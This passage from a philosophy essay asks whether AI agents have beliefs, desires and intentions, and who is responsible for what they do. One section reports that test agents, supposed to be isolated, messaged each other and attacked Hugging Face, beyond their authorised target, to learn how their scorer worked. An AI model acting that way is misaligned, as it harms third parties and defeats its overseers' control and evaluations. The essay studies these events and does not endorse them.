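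Bratman thought that intentions involve commitment, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a test from October 2026 that bears on this. Researchers interrupted an agent's written reasoning about moves on a grid at 240 points and added one sentence, which in one version said that the agent's second choice was the correct move. This sentence redirected the agent less when its first choice was already more probable, with a correlation of −0.42. The agent also became harder to redirect as its reasoning went on, and the correlation shrank to −0.18 once the researchers controlled for this.

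So the agent did not go along with the last thing in its text, which is part of what we would expect of a commitment. But the added sentence asserted that another move was correct without giving any evidence. A committed person would resist a bare assertion but change her mind if someone showed her a wall in the way. The experiment does not distinguish this kind of commitment from stubbornness.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The average places a system on one of five levels, which would help people decide how closely to supervise it. They have not yet validated the test, and they warn that systems might learn to game it. A system that scored 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level,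 although it is hard to see what it would intend. The score also describes a system's general tendencies, not whether it intended a particular outcome.

Loose descriptions can also make results look stronger than they are. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers showed models transcripts, asked whether each one came from an evaluation, and concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. But classifying a transcript on request is different from noticing unprompted that one is being tested. An experiment on intention has the same weakness if it shows only that a model can describe a plan.

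### Are beliefs and desires an empirical matter?

All these tests work better if we already have grounds for thinking that a system has beliefs and desires. List argues that research can provide these grounds. His paper is about free will, and it sets three conditions: the system must be an intentional agent, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its intentional states must make the difference to what it does.

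For the first condition, List defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of how things are to be. Critics object that language models give inconsistent answers to different prompts, so they have no stable states that could be beliefs. List answers with an argument from Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training only rewards a model for predicting text, but representing the world accurately would help it do that, just as people form accurate beliefs because they need them to invest money or get from Prague to Toronto. Whether a model does represent the world accurately is then "largely an empirical matter". List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found states in language models that encode places and dates and stay much the same when the wording of a prompt changes.

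List treats the other two conditions similarly. He thinks a system has alternatives in the sense that matters if it is best explained as choosing between options, even if its circuits allow only one result. This would also weaken the suggestion that AI systems cannot act for reasons because they lack two-way powers. For the third condition, he asks whether the action would still have happened without the intentional state, and whether the state would also have produced the action in similar circumstances. Researchers can investigate both questions with interventions.

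Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They point out that philosophers usually explain actions by an agent's mental states and its capacity to act for reasons, and that AI agents "are not known to have mental states as historically discussed". They infer that such systems seem to lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency, and that it is questionable to describe them as having it.

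It is reasonable to say that nobody knows whether AI agents have beliefs, but that is a reason to suspend judgement, not to conclude that they have none. Mitchell and colleagues need only the weaker claim, that nobody knows, for their main argument that people face greater risks the more control they hand over. A system could be dangerous to leave unsupervised whether or not it had beliefs.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes almost the opposite view. She holds that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, and argues that interpretability research has found states in language models that play the roles of human concepts. She thinks the critics confuse what a model was trained to do with how it does it. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, finds the evidence less conclusive. Language models adapt to a wide range of tasks, but they also change their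 answers because of irrelevant features of a prompt, which we would not expect of an agent with coherent goals.

Researchers can test whether a model contains stable states that track the world and guide its outputs, and the standards for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed would help. But such tests would not persuade anyone who thinks that beliefs require conscious experience. List's claim is therefore right if we accept a functional definition of belief, which he assumes without proving. His evidence concerns representations of places and dates, so it is some evidence of beliefs but none of desires, and an intention needs something like both.

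### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the program that scored their work operated, rather than to steal answers.

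Part of the evidence is what the agents wrote as they reasoned. METR had AI analysts label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. The analysts labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' work. They judged the main motive to be understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

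The circumstances also support this. Each task required the agent to submit a particular piece of data, and the agents had already worked out how to generate it. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and fail any agent that had cheated. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for genuine solutions.

This is close to a natural version of Ward and colleagues' test. The agents attacked even though they could already get the answer, so getting the answer was not enough to explain the attack. They believed they could not yet secure a passing score. They were wrong, because OpenAI had not set up the second check, but their mistake doesn't count against attributing the intention to them, since what an agent intends depends on what it believes.

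The percentages are much less certain than the general finding. METR did not have time to inspect the labels carefully, and its AI analysts had made errors elsewhere in the investigation. The two main motives were also hard to separate, because an agent might look for records of other agents' work to learn about the scorer, and some agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. METR could not run the main model, so it could not give new agents the scorer's code in advance and see whether they still joined in. That would have tested their motives more directly than relying on the agents' written testimony.

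The records also suggest that the agents foresaw that they might harm Hugging Face, though this was not their aim. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning that its task did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but continued to take part. Intruding on Hugging Face seems to have been a way to get information, while any harm to the company was more like the loss of Alice's car.

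### Whose intention is it?

List holds that agency belongs to an AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person chooses and her brain does not. This view fits the hospital assistant, in which the network only scores notes, the prover only derives what the rules forbid, and the control program skips forbidden drugs without working out which ones they are. If anything in the machine intends to satisfy the rules, it is the combination of all three.

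The intention may also belong to the designers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to design, so that an outcome is intentional if an algorithm is built the way it is in order to cause that outcome. The hospital's designers wrote the allergy rule to prevent reactions, and would not have written it if penicillins never caused any. They therefore intended to prevent reactions, while the assistant intended at most to satisfy a rule. Both can be true, just as a clerk can follow a procedure without knowing its purpose.

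But a designer's intentions cannot explain everything a trained system does. Nobody at the hospital intended the network to respond to line breaks, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face.

In the Hugging Face case, about 95 per cent of the agents were separate runs of one model, so there are also more things the intention might belong to: each run, the model or the group. Some agents took assignments from others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest, which looks like serving a common aim. List thinks corporations can be agents, so he could allow that a well-organised group of AI agents might be one too. However, METR's figures count the motives of individual runs. To attribute an intention to the group, we would also want to know whether its plans stayed stable as members came and went, and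 whether members gave up conflicting plans of their own.

### Intention and responsibility

Even if a machine intended what it did, it would not necessarily be responsible for it. List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires the ability to think in moral terms. Great apes, for example, plausibly make choices, but we do not put them on trial. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility requires more than a part in causing something, namely agency structured by reasons and commitments and the capacity to attribute actions to oneself.

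Someone can be responsible for what a machine does even if the machine has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI programs have none, and worry that companies could escape liability where the law requires an intention. They propose two remedies that the law already uses elsewhere. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they could ignore intentions and require reasonable care from the people who design and use it. In both cases the people or companies are liable, and they cannot lower the standard of care by using a program in place of an employee.

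A court that presumes an intention in this way has not found out whether the machine has one. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also make this distinction, and suggest factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, without making the system a legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), thinks legal status is the wrong thing to argue about. The law has long treated corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. Some AI agents act with no identifiable person in that position.

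Suppose a nurse fits "Rash after amoxicillin" onto one line of the form. The network gives the note a score of 0.11, so the allergy never becomes a premise, and the patient gets amoxicillin and has a reaction. By Ward and colleagues' test, neither the assistant nor its designers intended this. If the engineer had no reason to check the effect of line breaks, the reaction might count as an accident. But if identifiable people at the hospital had seen her table of scores and kept the assistant running, they could have foreseen the reaction, and the hospital would be responsible for the harm whatever we decide about the machine.
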